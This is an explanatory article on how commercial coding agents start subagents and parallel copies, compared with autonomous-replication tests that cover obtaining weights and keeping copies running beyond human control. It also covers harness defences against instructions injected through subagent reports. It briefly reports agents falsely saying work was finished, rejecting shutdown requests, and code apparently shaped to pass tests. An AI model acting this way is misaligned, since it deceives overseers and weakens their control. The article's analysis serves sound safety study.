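# Subagents and self-started copies in commercial AI products, compared with autonomous replication

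## What it means for a model to start a copy of itself

Commercial coding agents are programs in which a language model writes, runs and edits software for a user. Many now let the model start other sessions of itself, which product documentation calls subagents, give each one part of the work, and combine the results. Since 2023, AI safety researchers have also been testing models for autonomous replication, in which a model gets its own weights running on other computers and keeps them running without human control. People describe both as a model "copying itself", although they duplicate very different things.

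### Weights, instances and harnesses

A language model consists of its weights, a file of numbers set during training. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. They take up 595 gigabytes, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) expected that people could run the model privately on a pair of $10,000 desktop computers. The vendors of Codex and Claude Code, two widely used coding agents, keep the weights of their main models on servers they control, and customers use the models over the internet.

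Inference is running the weights to produce output. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), Michael Bolin of OpenAI explains how inference fits into Codex, the company's coding agent. A program on the user's computer, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. It sends the prompt to a server, where the model reads it as tokens (integers that stand for pieces of text) and generates new ones. The output is either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, such as run a command and report what it printed. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This loop can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a message for the user.

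The model only produces text. Files change when the harness or another tool acts on that text, so the harness is a natural place to enforce limits. However, Codex's sandbox covers only its built-in command tool, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

An instance is one running session of a model, with its own conversation. Bolin explains that Codex's requests are stateless, meaning that each one contains the whole conversation so the server doesn't need to store the previous one. An instance therefore amounts to a growing transcript and a harness that keeps submitting it to the weights. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service for long-running agents that stores the transcript separately from the harness. If the harness crashes, a new one retrieves the transcript and resumes from the last event.

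The transcript is limited by the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that one inference call can handle. Willison puts the usual limit at about 1,000,000 tokens and notes that benchmarks often show better results below 200,000. Reading a large codebase can use up much of the window on material the model needs only once. The main practical reason to start a subagent is that it does this reading in its own context window and returns a summary.

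### One instance plans, others carry out parts

Most products use an orchestrator, an instance that divides the task, starts subagents and combines their results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes an early commercial version, built for searching the web. A lead agent plans how to answer the user's question and saves the plan outside its context window in case the conversation outgrows the window. It then creates subagents with specific research tasks, which search independently in their own context windows and send back their findings. The lead agent combines these and either starts more subagents or finishes. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a stock index, the system found the answers by splitting the list among subagents, while a single agent searching one step at a time failed.

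Subagents do not have to run the same model as the orchestrator. When Anthropic tested its research system, it used a larger model as the orchestrator and smaller ones as subagents. Self-instantiation is the narrower case in which a model starts another instance of the same model. According to Anthropic's documentation, subagents that users define in Claude Code run the same model as the orchestrator by default, but either the user or the model can choose a different one.

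### Three meanings of "copy"

In *Subagents*, a chapter of his guide to coding agents, Simon Willison writes that when a coding agent uses a subagent, it "effectively dispatches a fresh copy of ...". In his example, he asked Claude Code to change a page on his website that compares versions of a text, so that it would show altered characters in a darker colour. Before editing anything, the model started a subagent with written instructions to find the templates, Python code, JavaScript and styling behind the comparison view, along with folders to search and keywords to try. After a few seconds, the subagent returned a summary with the file and line numbers of the relevant function, which gave the first instance what it needed to make the change.

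In that episode, the harness opened a second transcript, put the brief at the top and submitted it to weights that the vendor was already running. No part of the model was moved or duplicated. A copy in this sense is a new conversation served by the same hosted weights. A normal subagent receives little beyond its brief, so it does not inherit the memory of the instance that started it. Claude Code also has a "fork", which reuses the prompt of the existing conversation and so is closer to the everyday meaning of "copy". Both the original and the copy stop when the vendor stops answering requests.

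A copy can also be **a new machine** for the agent to work on. Agents often act inside a container, a sealed-off software environment that behaves like a separate computer. *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the model and its harness the "brain" and the containers and tools the "hands". The brain calls a container like any other tool, and one brain can have many containers or none. If a container dies, the harness reports the failure to the model, which can request a replacement built to a standard recipe. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, customers can host the sandbox on their own infrastructure. The sandbox is a place to run code and edit files, and the model stays on the vendor's side of the connection, though someone watching the customer's infrastructure might think a new AI had arrived there.

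The remaining sense is **a second set of weights** running on another computer. This takes far more work, because a person or agent has to obtain the file, move what may be hundreds of gigabytes, find a machine with enough memory, install inference software and connect a harness. Connecting the harness is probably the easiest step. Bolin notes that Codex can send its requests to any server that implements the right interface, so a harness mostly needs a new address. Once the second set is running, the vendor cannot stop it by closing an account or refusing requests.

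Recent tests of autonomous replication involve this last kind of copy. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, describes a copy as "serving a set of model weights and running an agent script". An ordinary subagent is a new conversation, sometimes with a new machine to work on. For Willison's subagent to count as a copy in the *RepliBench* sense, Claude would have had to place its own weights on another computer, start the subagent there and keep it running after he closed the session.

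Whether a copy is authorised is separate from whether it duplicates the model's weights. A company that installs an open-weight model on a second server has legitimately copied the weights. An unauthorised copy can also be just a new session, with no weights copied. In the earlier design of its service, Anthropic kept access credentials in the same container as the code its model wrote, and it warned that an attacker who obtained them could "spawn fresh, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them". Those sessions would be new conversations on Anthropic's own servers, and Anthropic could still shut them off.

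### The 2023 definition of autonomous replication and adaptation

When OpenAI used the phrase "autonomously replicate" in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it traced the idea to the Morris worm, a program that spread itself across computers in 1988. The report includes a preliminary test of GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, and a footnote about the test already uses "copies" in two senses. The test program let the model "delegate to copies of itself", which meant opening new conversations. ARC then tested whether the model could "set up copies of itself", which meant getting new agents running. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was probably not yet capable of replicating and gathering resources on its own.

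*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) gave the concern its standard name, autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). The paper came from ARC Evals, then ARC's evaluation team and now a separate organisation called METR. ARA is the ability of a language-model agent to acquire resources, create copies of itself and adapt to novel challenges outside a controlled setting. Copying is only one part of this, so an agent that could install itself on a new server but could not pay the next bill, or cope when a provider closed its account, would fall short.

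This definition does not require an agent to steal its weights. Two of the twelve test tasks were to write a language-model agent that used OpenAI's interface, and to write a script that restarted the agent whenever its machine rebooted. An agent that passed both would have set up a new machine, but the model would still have been on OpenAI's servers. Later work set stricter requirements. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) contrasts the 2023 tasks with its own test, in which the model's full set of parameters has to end up on a target machine. The AI Security Institute lists four abilities that replication requires: obtaining the weights, getting the copy running on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and persistence, meaning that the copy keeps its access and avoids coming back under human control.

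Some projects use the word "self-replicating" for something in between. In early 2026, a developer known as Sigil released "automaton", described as a self-replicating agent that needs no human operator and "stops existing" if it cannot pay for its computing. This description covers who pays for the computing but not where the model's weights are. An agent could fit it by renting a server for its offspring and buying inference from a commercial vendor. It would then meet much of the 2023 definition but still depend on a company that could cut off its access.

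The 2023 tests also provided the first evidence on how delegation relates to replication. The agents that ARC Evals tested could hand work to subagents with a fresh context, yet ARC Evals judged them far from capable of ARA. Delegating was easy because the program around the model provided a way to do it. This is weak evidence about today's models, which are much stronger, but it shows that a model can start new instances of itself long before it can replicate autonomously.

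### From hobby projects to a standard feature

The idea reached the public in the same spring. Auto-GPT, which Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, could break a goal into subtasks and launch new agents to complete them, Fast Company Middle East reported. A rival project, BabyAGI, began as 105 lines of code, and other developers soon added the ability to generate more agents. Anthropic had a commercial research product built on subagents by June 2025. Many programmers were still coordinating agents themselves that year. In November, Willison had six terminal windows open, each running the same instructions on a different project. Models took over more of this work in the following months. In January 2026, Cursor described running hundreds of agents at once on a single project, with planners creating tasks for workers, and Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which was trained to split a task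 among up to 100 subagents. OpenAI made subagents generally available in Codex on 16 March 2026, by which time Willison considered the pattern widely supported. In November 2026, Lingming Zhang's *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* took the feature for granted in Codex and Claude Code and examined when it is worth the extra cost.

### Two questions

Testers once examined a model's ability to start a copy of itself as part of the danger of autonomous replication. Companies now sell that ability, which raises two questions that are easy to confuse.

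One question is whether commercial AI products already exercise most of the planning and coordination that autonomous replication needs. These skills include breaking a long goal into steps, briefing other instances, keeping track of them, recovering when one fails and merging the results. A product exercises them if its models actually use them in ordinary commercial work. Answering the question requires separating the parts of replication that depend on planning and coordination from those that depend on something else, such as getting past a bank's identity check.

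Commercial agents that start copies of themselves may differ from autonomously replicating models only in permission, or also in ability. Every commercial agent is limited to the tools, credentials, machines, budget and running time that its operator allows. Suppose an operator allowed everything replication uses, including servers, money and read access to the weights. If the model could then copy itself and keep the copies running, permission would have been the only difference. If it still failed at some step, the difference would lie partly in ability. The evidence has to come from end-to-end tests, in which a model must complete every step in one run, since the AI Security Institute cautions that success on every component of its benchmark would not guarantee success at the whole.

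When a vendor guards a model's weights, permission and ability are hard to separate, because the vendor withholds permission through security that also takes skill to defeat. An open-weight model doesn't face this obstacle, since its weights can be downloaded. The answer to the second question may therefore be different for Kimi than for Claude or GPT.

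## How a product starts a copy

A model starts a subagent by making a tool call, which the harness checks before opening the new instance. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the reference page for subagents in Claude Code, describes each step.

Suppose a programmer maintains the lending software of a public library in Chicago. Members complain that they get overdue notices for books they returned on the evening of the due date. The programmer opens Claude Code in the project folder, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model, and asks it to find and fix the cause.

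### The model writes a brief

The model can call a tool named Agent, and its prompt includes a short description of each kind of subagent it may start. Claude Code comes with three main kinds. Explore searches and reads code but can't edit files, Plan gathers background for a proposed plan, and the general-purpose kind can both investigate and make changes. Users can add others, such as a code reviewer, by writing a file with a name, a description and instructions. Claude decides whether to delegate by comparing the user's request and the conversation so far with the subagents' descriptions. A user can also make Claude use a particular subagent by typing its name after an @ sign.

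The vendor's instructions also affect how readily the model delegates. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.215* (2026), a release tracker's entry for 19 July, that version instructed Claude not to start subagents unless the user asked for them or named a type of subagent. A request for thoroughness was no longer enough to start several. According to Anthropic's current page, Claude delegates on its own whenever a task matches a subagent's description. A vendor can evidently change this behavior with a software update, without retraining the model.

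In the library example, Claude has to find every piece of code that decides whether a loan is late, which could mean reading dozens of files. It calls the Agent tool, chooses Explore and writes this brief:

> Members who return a book on the evening of its due date still get an overdue notice. Find every place in this repository that checks whether a loan is late. Start in `loans/` and `notices/`, and search for `due_date`, `returned_at` and `is_overdue`. For each place, give the file and line number and the time zone the code uses to compare dates. Do not edit anything. Keep the report under 300 words.

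Claude writes the brief even when the user has picked the subagent by name. Claude can also set other options in the call, such as a different model or a separate working copy of the repository. For the Explore subagent, Claude also specifies how thorough the search should be.

### The harness checks the request

At this point the new instance is only a request in the transcript. The harness checks the request against the settings, where a user or company can block the Agent tool altogether or just one kind of subagent. The call also fails if 20 subagents are already running in the session, and Claude gets an error message with an instruction not to retry. A call for a subagent whose definition would leave it with no tools usually fails too.

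Users can change the limit of 20 subagents running at once. The harness doesn't check this limit when Claude resumes a finished subagent, so the number running can rise above it. Sessions with a setting called ultracode are exempt. There is no limit on how many subagents one session can start in total. Anthropic removed an earlier cap of 200 per session in the first week of August so that long sessions could keep starting new subagents (Anthropic, 2026).

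### What the new instance inherits

If the request passes, the harness opens an empty conversation and adds the instructions for that kind of subagent, some details of the environment such as the working folder, and the brief. Most subagents also receive the project's CLAUDE.md files, where users write standing instructions, and a snapshot of the repository's state. Explore starts without either, which makes it faster and cheaper.

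The library's Explore subagent doesn't have its parent's memory or the notes Claude Code keeps between sessions. It has the information about the evening returns only because Claude included a sentence about them in the brief. Without that sentence, the subagent would have had to infer why time zones mattered.

By default, a subagent runs on the same model as the Claude that starts it. Claude can choose a different model in the tool call, and the user can choose one in the subagent's definition or in the settings. In the library example nobody does, so Explore runs on Opus 5.5 and counts as self-instantiation. If the programmer had been running Claude Fable, another Anthropic model, on an ordinary subscription, Explore would have run on Opus instead. A product setting that the user may never notice can therefore determine whether a subagent is a copy of its parent.

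A subagent normally starts in the same folder on the same computer, so its edits change the user's own files. The user or Claude can ask for a worktree, a separate working copy of the repository. The harness then blocks commands that would run in the original copy and deletes the worktree if the subagent makes no changes.

The new instance starts with all but a few of its parent's tools. It can't end the main conversation or use the question tool to ask the user anything. Subagents that run in the background get a shorter list, but they can still run commands, edit files and search the web. A subagent's definition can also connect it to outside tools that the main conversation lacks.

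By default, a subagent takes on the main conversation's permission mode, which sets what needs approval. The subagent's definition can sometimes set another mode, but it can't skip approval prompts unless the main conversation already does. If the main conversation skips them, so does every subagent, regardless of its definition. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a separate classifier automatically reviews commands so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. The classifier applies the main conversation's rules to subagents too.

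### Working, reporting and ending

Claude Code has run subagents in the background by default since the start of July 2026 (Anthropic, *Week 27 · June 29*, 2026). Previously, the main conversation paused until the subagent finished. Now Claude can look at the notice templates while Explore searches. When a background subagent needs approval for an action, the request appears in the main session with the subagent's name. The programmer can refuse that action without stopping the subagent.

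Suppose Explore reads 30 files and finds that the returns desk compares dates in Chicago time, while the nightly notice job uses Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). When it is evening in Chicago, it can already be the next day in UTC. In a few sentences, Explore reports the mismatch and where each time zone is used. The contents of the files stay in Explore's transcript, and Claude receives the report as a notification in a later turn.

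Before Claude reads a subagent's report, the harness scans it, because the subagent may have read a file or web page containing instructions aimed at the main conversation. If any text in the report imitates the harness's own messages, the harness alters that text to read as ordinary text. It adds a warning if the report mentions settings that turn off permission checks. A header also tells Claude that instructions in the report carry no authority from the user. Anthropic cautions that the scan doesn't judge whether content is malicious. Any action Claude takes because of the report still goes through the session's normal permission checks.

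Claude now corrects the notice job. The Explore subagent has finished, and Claude can't resume that kind. Claude can resume most other subagents by sending them a message. The harness keeps their transcripts for 30 days by default, and a resumed subagent starts again with its whole history. If the user stopped a subagent, Claude can't resume it with a message until the user has restarted it.

A subagent can also end early if Claude stops it, an error interrupts it, or it reaches the turn limit set in its definition. Users who run Claude Code from the command line can set a spending cap for the session. Background subagents used to be able to keep spending after the session reached its cap. Anthropic's *Week 30 · July 20–24, 2026* (2026) announced that Claude now can't start more subagents once the session reaches the cap, and that the harness stops those running in the background.

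### Subagents that start subagents

Since June 2026, a Claude Code subagent has been able to start another subagent. Older guides state the previous rule, that it can't. Anthropic's *Week 24 · June 8–12, 2026* (2026) announced the feature with a cap of five levels, "to prevent runaway concurrent trees". Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents*, a third-party guide, dates the change to 9 June and notes that Anthropic's documentation still gave the old rule in three places.

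Six weeks later, in the release of 21 July, Anthropic turned nesting off by default. The same release introduced the limit of 20 to prevent a single message from starting an unlimited number of background agents (Ishikawa, 2026, *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates*). Users could turn nesting back on by setting an environment variable, a value that a program reads when it starts. According to Anthropic's current documentation, nesting is on again by default, to a depth of three layers below the main conversation. The same variable changes this depth, and a value of 1 turns nesting off.

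With three layers, Claude could ask a reviewer to check the library's repair, and the reviewer could start a verifier for each problem it found. Each verifier could then start a third layer of subagents. The harness withholds the Agent tool from that layer, so those subagents must do their work themselves. In an ordinary terminal session, each parent waits for its children, and only the top subagent's summary reaches the main conversation. Children run on their parent's model by default, so if the reviewer ran on Haiku, a cheaper model, its verifiers would too.

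A fork keeps its parent's conversation, model and tools. It suits work that would otherwise need a very long brief, or that calls for several attempts from the same starting point. Fork mode, which lets Claude start forks without being asked, has been on by default in Claude Code since the week covered by Anthropic's *Week 33 · August 10–14, 2026* (2026). A fork can't start further forks.

Between June and December 2026, the default depth went from one layer to five, back to one, and then to three. Anthropic made each change in the harness. The defaults reflect what the company considered sensible and affordable, and are poor evidence of how many layers the model could manage.

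### Codex and OpenClaw

OpenAI's Codex leaves more of the initial decision to people. According to its documentation in mid-2026, Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked, which the user could do in one sentence. In OpenAI's example, the user lists six things to check in a proposed code change, including security and test flakiness, and adds "Spawn one agent per point, wait for all of them".

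According to OpenAI's current documentation, Codex can also delegate when a project's instructions call for it. These instructions can be in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions similar to CLAUDE.md, or in a skill, a reusable set of instructions for a particular job. A colleague who edits AGENTS.md can therefore make Codex delegate in sessions where nobody has asked it to. In ChatGPT Work, which runs its agents on OpenAI's hosted systems, the model can delegate on its own at the highest setting, Ultra, when parallel agents would markedly improve speed or quality.

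Codex's subagents inherit the parent's sandbox policy and any approval settings the user has changed during the session. Those changes override the settings in the subagent's own file. If an action needs approval and there is no way to ask for it, the action fails and the parent receives the error. Subagents also use the parent's model and amount of reasoning unless the request or the settings specify otherwise. OpenAI recommends a smaller model, gpt-5.6-terra, for lighter work.

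In mid-2026, Codex allowed six open agent threads and one layer of subagents by default. OpenAI advised against allowing more layers without a specific need, because broad instructions could then lead to "repeated fan-out", increasing costs and delays. OpenAI's current list of settings includes a cap on open threads, for which Codex chooses the default, but no setting for the number of layers.

Sometimes neither the user nor the model picks the number of copies directly. An experimental Codex tool from mid-2026 took a spreadsheet and started one worker for each row, with a default time limit of 30 minutes per worker. If a worker exited without reporting, the harness marked its row with an error. Claude Code's dynamic workflows, which Anthropic's *What's new* (2026) lists under late May, are similar. Claude plans the work while writing a script, which then runs as ordinary software and starts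 dozens to hundreds of subagents.

OpenClaw is a general agent framework rather than a coding product. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, its subagents can delegate to a depth of five, which is both the default and the maximum. They inherit tool and sandbox restrictions. The sample configuration allows each agent five active children. If every agent used that allowance down to the default depth, there would be 3,905 subagents below the first agent (5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125). OpenClaw therefore also needs its separate global limit on how many run at once. Claude Code's limit of 20 serves this purpose because it covers all the layers together.

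### A coordinator that opens cloud sessions

Subagents in Claude Code belong to a single session. Projects, another Claude Code feature, lets Claude start whole sessions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code Docs*, the user gives Claude a stream of related tasks in one conversation, and Claude runs them as parallel cloud sessions that share repositories, instructions and memory. In agent view, by contrast, Anthropic says the user starts each session and it runs on the user's own machine.

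A cloud session runs on a virtual machine (a simulated computer on someone else's hardware) that downloads its own copy of the repository. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web*, the session keeps running after the user closes the browser. When it finishes, the user can turn its work into a pull request, a proposed change for other people to review. For the library, a coordinator could open separate sessions to repair the notice job, look for the same mistake in reservation reminders, and write tests, and all three would run at the same time, even with the programmer's laptop closed.

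The machine may also belong to the customer. In August 2026, Anthropic opened a public beta that lets organisations run cloud sessions on their own computers or in their own containers, with access to internal services. An administrator must first allow this. Separately, Anthropic requires the Claude GitHub App for sessions within a project, so the coordinator depends on people having connected the code in advance.

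Claude Code also has experimental agent teams, whose members share a task list and send each other messages. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* says that Claude can start teammates without asking the user to confirm, though teammates can't start teammates of their own.

### Who decides what

According to a HexDocs guide to a Codex software kit, settings cap the number of threads and the depth, while the prompt determines whether Codex delegates, how many subagents it starts and which kind it uses. The table applies a similar division to Claude Code and Codex. "User" includes anyone who writes the settings or project instructions, such as a company administrator. The entries describe the products as of late 2026 unless they give another date.

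| Decision | Claude Code subagents | Codex subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to delegate | **Model**, unless the user names a subagent or blocks the tool | **User**, in a request or project instructions |
| How many copies | **Model**; the harness stops new starts at 20 running at once by default | **User** or **model**, depending on the request; the harness caps open threads |
| Which model | **Model** or **user**; otherwise the harness uses the parent's | **User**; otherwise the harness uses the parent's |
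| The brief | **Model** | **Model**, following the user's division of the work |
| The machine | **User**, by choosing where the session runs; the model can ask for a separate worktree | **User**, by choosing where the session runs |
| The tools | **Harness**, starting from the parent's tools; the user can add or remove some | **Harness**, starting from the parent's settings; the user can change them for each kind of subagent |
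| The budget | **User**, through a plan or spending cap that the harness enforces | **User**, through time limits on batch jobs that the harness enforced (mid-2026) |
| When a copy ends | **Model**, by finishing or stopping it; the user can stop it, and the harness enforces limits | **Model**, by finishing or closing it; the user can ask for it to stop |

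## How copies divide and combine work

Copies running at the same time need a way to keep their work consistent. They have the same weights, and so the same general knowledge, but each has its own transcript. A copy can learn what another has planned, found or changed only by reading text, such as a brief, report, message or file.

Suppose two copies tried to repair the library's overdue notices, each unaware of the other. One copy could switch the notice job from UTC to Chicago time while the other switched the returns desk from Chicago time to UTC. Either repair would work alone, but together they would swap the two time zones and leave the bug in place. Because the copies edited different files, the software that combines their changes would report no conflict.

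### Reporting to the orchestrator

Most products reduce this risk by sending everything through the orchestrator, which can choose one time zone before any subagent edits a file. The subagents don't need information about each other.

The orchestrator's understanding of the project then depends on the quality of the reports it gets. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Wilson Lin describes a swarm of several hundred agents that the coding-tool company Cursor ran in early 2026. Each worker finished by writing a "handoff" that covered its work, concerns, findings and any departures from the plan. The harness passed the handoff to the agent that had requested the task, which could then revise its plan even if it had considered its part finished.

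An orchestrator can also have too much to do. In an earlier Cursor design, a single agent had to plan, start workers, check on them, review and merge their code, and decide when the project was complete. It paused at random, did the workers' tasks itself, and said it had finished when it hadn't. Cursor also tried an "integrator", an agent that all finished work had to pass through, but removed it because hundreds of workers were waiting on it. In the design Cursor kept, a planner could hand part of its job to a subplanner, which could do the same in turn, so no agent had to read every report.

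### Task lists, locks and messages

Copies can also divide work among themselves. In Claude Code's agent teams, which are off by default, an orchestrator coordinates the copies, and the copies can also communicate directly with each other. The user's main session acts as the orchestrator, called the team lead, and each teammate is a full Claude Code session. Anthropic says that teammates start without the lead's conversation.

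The lead writes a shared list of tasks, each marked as pending, in progress or completed. A task can depend on others, and no teammate can claim it until those are completed. For the library, writing tests for the new notice job might depend on repairing the job first. When a teammate marks the repair as completed, the harness makes the test-writing task available. The lead can assign tasks, or a teammate that finishes one can claim the next.

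Two teammates might see the same free task on the list at the same moment and both start on it. The harness prevents this with a file lock, which only one process can hold at a time. Whichever teammate gets the lock first claims the task, and the other finds it taken.

Teammates can send each other messages by name, which the harness stores in a mailbox file for each recipient. The harness labels every message as coming from another Claude session, so a teammate can't give consent on the user's behalf. A teammate also can't get around a refused action by asking another teammate to do it. In auto mode, the classifier reads each message before delivery and can block it. The lead sends a shutdown request to end a teammate's session, but the teammate may reject it with an explanation. The user can stop a teammate directly.

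Some of this supervision is weaker than it appears. A teammate that starts in plan mode must submit a plan before it edits anything, but the harness approves the plan immediately, without the lead reading it. Ordinary permission checks still apply to the edits.

Anthropic also lists ways the models mishandle the arrangement. Teammates sometimes forget to mark a task as complete, which blocks every task that depends on it. The lead may declare the team finished while tasks remain. Two teammates that edit the same file overwrite each other's changes, so Anthropic advises giving each one its own files. It also suggests starting with three to five teammates.

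Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor first tried to coordinate agents of equal status, with no lead. The agents recorded who was doing what in a shared file, which each agent had to lock before changing and unlock afterwards. Agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it or edited the file without it, and 20 agents got through about as much work as two or three. Cursor then dropped the lock and let an agent write to the file only if nobody had changed it since that agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents still chose small, safe changes and avoided hard problems. Claude Code's harness avoids at least the forgotten locks, because ordinary software takes and releases them.

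### Separate working copies of the code

A task list keeps two copies from choosing the same task, but their edits can still conflict. Human programmers handle the same problem with version control. Each person works on a separate copy of the code, saves a set of changes as a commit, and merges it into a shared version. Git, the most widely used version control system, can usually combine edits to different parts of a file automatically. If two people have changed the same lines, Git reports a merge conflict, and someone has to decide what the combined text should be.

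Copies that share a single folder can disrupt each other's work, as Jarred Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. Sumner created Bun, a program for running JavaScript, and Anthropic has owned the company behind it since December 2025. He used Claude to translate Bun's 1,448 source files from the programming language Zig into Rust. About two minutes into the full run, one instance used a Git command that set aside all uncommitted changes in the folder, including those of other instances. Another instance restored them, and then a third command discarded uncommitted work altogether.

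A separate working copy for every instance would have filled the disk. Sumner had Claude add a rule to the workflow that banned every Git command except one that commits a specific file. Later, to speed up the job, Sumner split it across four working copies, with 16 instances in each.

The 64 instances had little need to communicate because they shared a rulebook for the translation. Anthropic (2026) describes a method, based largely on Sumner's, that replaces several kinds of message with ordinary software. A script determines which files remain by checking which translations exist on disk, so no instance has to report when it finishes. In the last stage, only one program may rebuild the software. It collects the instances' repairs, rebuilds once, reruns the affected tests and returns the results. Bun's translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. The new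 version passed all of Bun's existing tests before Sumner merged it, but 19 regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did) turned up afterwards.

Separate memories are an advantage when one copy checks another's work. Two further instances reviewed each piece of Bun's new code. They saw the changes but none of the author's reasoning, and were instructed to assume that the code was wrong. One reviewer found that a plausible piece of code that had compiled without errors would free the same block of memory twice.

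### Anthropic's C compiler

In February 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, without an orchestrator, to write a C compiler. They had to write it from scratch in Rust, and it had to be able to compile Linux. Nicholas Carlini describes the experiment in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*.

Each instance worked in its own container with its own copy of the code, and went through the same steps:

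1. It chose a task and claimed it by writing a small text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a folder called `current_tasks`. If two instances claimed the same task, Git's synchronisation forced the second to choose another.
2. It did the work, fetched and merged what the others had changed in the meantime, and sent its own changes to the shared repository.
3. It deleted the lock file. A short script then started a new session in a fresh container.

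The script ran forever, with permission prompts turned off. The instances had no mailbox and no list of goals from a lead, so a new session had to work out the state of the project from the code, the lock files and earlier sessions' notes. These locks worked better than Cursor's, perhaps because each covered only one task, so an instance that failed to delete its lock file would block only that task.

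Over two weeks, the instances ran nearly 2,000 sessions, reading 2 billion tokens and writing 140 million. This cost just under $20,000, or about $10 per session. The resulting 100,000-line compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families. It also compiles several large programs, including the database PostgreSQL, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

The compiler also has clear gaps. On ordinary PC processors, Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start up. The instances' version of that code was nearly twice the permitted size, so their compiler calls GCC, an established compiler, for that part. The instances' assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable, and Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. The programs their compiler produces run less efficiently than GCC's with all optimisation switched off.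 Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. Carlini tried to remove several of these limitations but didn't fully succeed.

Although no agent was in charge, Carlini had arranged much of the coordination in advance. Most of the human effort went into the tests and other feedback that an instance used to judge whether it was making progress. Carlini found test suites, wrote build scripts for existing software and limited how much text the tests printed, so that the output wouldn't fill the context window. Claude would also spend hours running tests if left alone, so Carlini added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of them. Each instance kept the same sample from run to run, so it could notice when it had broken something, and the different instances' samples together covered all the tests. When the instances began breaking each other's work, Carlini added automatic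 checks that a commit had to pass.

Carlini's largest intervention came when the instances started compiling Linux. Until then, each instance could work on a different failing test or small program. Linux was a single task, so all 16 instances ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. The models were already able to write the fixes, but a human found the way to divide the work. Carlini wrote a new test program that compiled most of Linux's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting system failed, the fault was in the files compiled with Claude's compiler, and further rounds could narrow it down. Different instances could then find different bugs in different files.

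Within that framework, the models chose their own tasks, worked out most of the compiler's design from a short specification, resolved frequent merge conflicts and kept records of failed approaches for later sessions. Carlini gave a few of them standing roles, such as removing duplicate code or maintaining the documentation.

Chris Lattner, who built the compiler Clang, reviewed the code as an outsider in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He found a coherent textbook design, with its basic architecture already in place in the first major commit. That probably made the rest of the work easier to share. Instances with the same weights have all learned how textbooks arrange a compiler, so they need to exchange less information than they would on an unfamiliar design. Lattner also found choices that seemed aimed at passing the tests, and doubted that the compiler would work well beyond them. Any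 group of agents that relies on tests to coordinate faces this risk, because the tests become the only shared statement of the goal.

The model mattered as well. Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same project, and Opus 4.5, the previous version, wrote a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program.

### Cursor's old and new swarms

In early 2026, Cursor's agent swarm spent a week building a web browser. It produced more than a million lines of code, but the browser fell far short of polished software. In July 2026, according to Lin in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Cursor compared that swarm with one that had a redesigned harness. Both used the same models and had the same amount of time to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database engine, in Rust.

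The agents had SQLite's 835-page manual but no internet access. Cursor withheld SQLite's source code, tests and finished program, though the models had very likely seen the source code in training, since it has been public for many years. Cursor graded the results with a suite of millions of database queries whose correct answers are known, and never told the agents about the suite.

#### Planners, workers and version control

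The swarm is organized as a tree. A planner at the root splits the goal into parts and can pass a part to another planner, which splits it again. Workers at the ends of the branches each carry out one narrow task. Planners never write code, which keeps details from filling up their context windows, and a worker can use its whole window for its task because it never plans. Lin suspects that saving context this way contributes more to the swarm's success than working in parallel does.

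All the agents commit their changes to the same version control system. Git allows only one process at a time to carry out certain operations, which is rarely a problem for a single developer but slows down hundreds of agents. The browser swarm peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. Cursor wrote a replacement for Git that, according to Lin, has peaked at about 1,000 commits a second. In the SQLite run that Lin describes in most detail, the new swarm made only about 1,000 commits in two hours.

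#### What went wrong at high speed

Planners that were unaware of each other solved the same problem in incompatible ways, like the two copies in the library example. Lin calls this "split-brain design". Cursor now instructs planners to make design decisions themselves before delegating, and to ensure that no two branches of the tree have to settle the same question.

Even planners with information about each other sometimes reversed each other's edits. Planners now record decisions in shared design documents. Code that relies on a decision includes a reference to the document, and the Rust compiler checks that reference. If two documents conflict, a separate agent reconciles them, and the result reaches the affected code through the references.

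Workers handled merge conflicts badly, usually by overwriting the other agent's change or dropping their own. In January, Lin had written that workers could handle conflicts themselves. The new swarm gives each conflict to a neutral agent. Conflicts also piled up in a few large files to which all the workers added a little. A worker can now flag such a file, which stops new commits to it until another agent has split it.

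Another problem was that the models had learned in training to leave a project's central code alone, even when it needed to change. Cursor now lets an agent make such a change and explain it in a comment. Everything that relied on the old version then fails to compile, and each agent that encounters the error finds the comment and adapts its own part. The agents also maintain a "Field Guide", a folder of notes on surprises they have encountered. The harness shows the folder's index to every new agent, and a length limit forces the agents to choose what to keep.

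#### Results and costs

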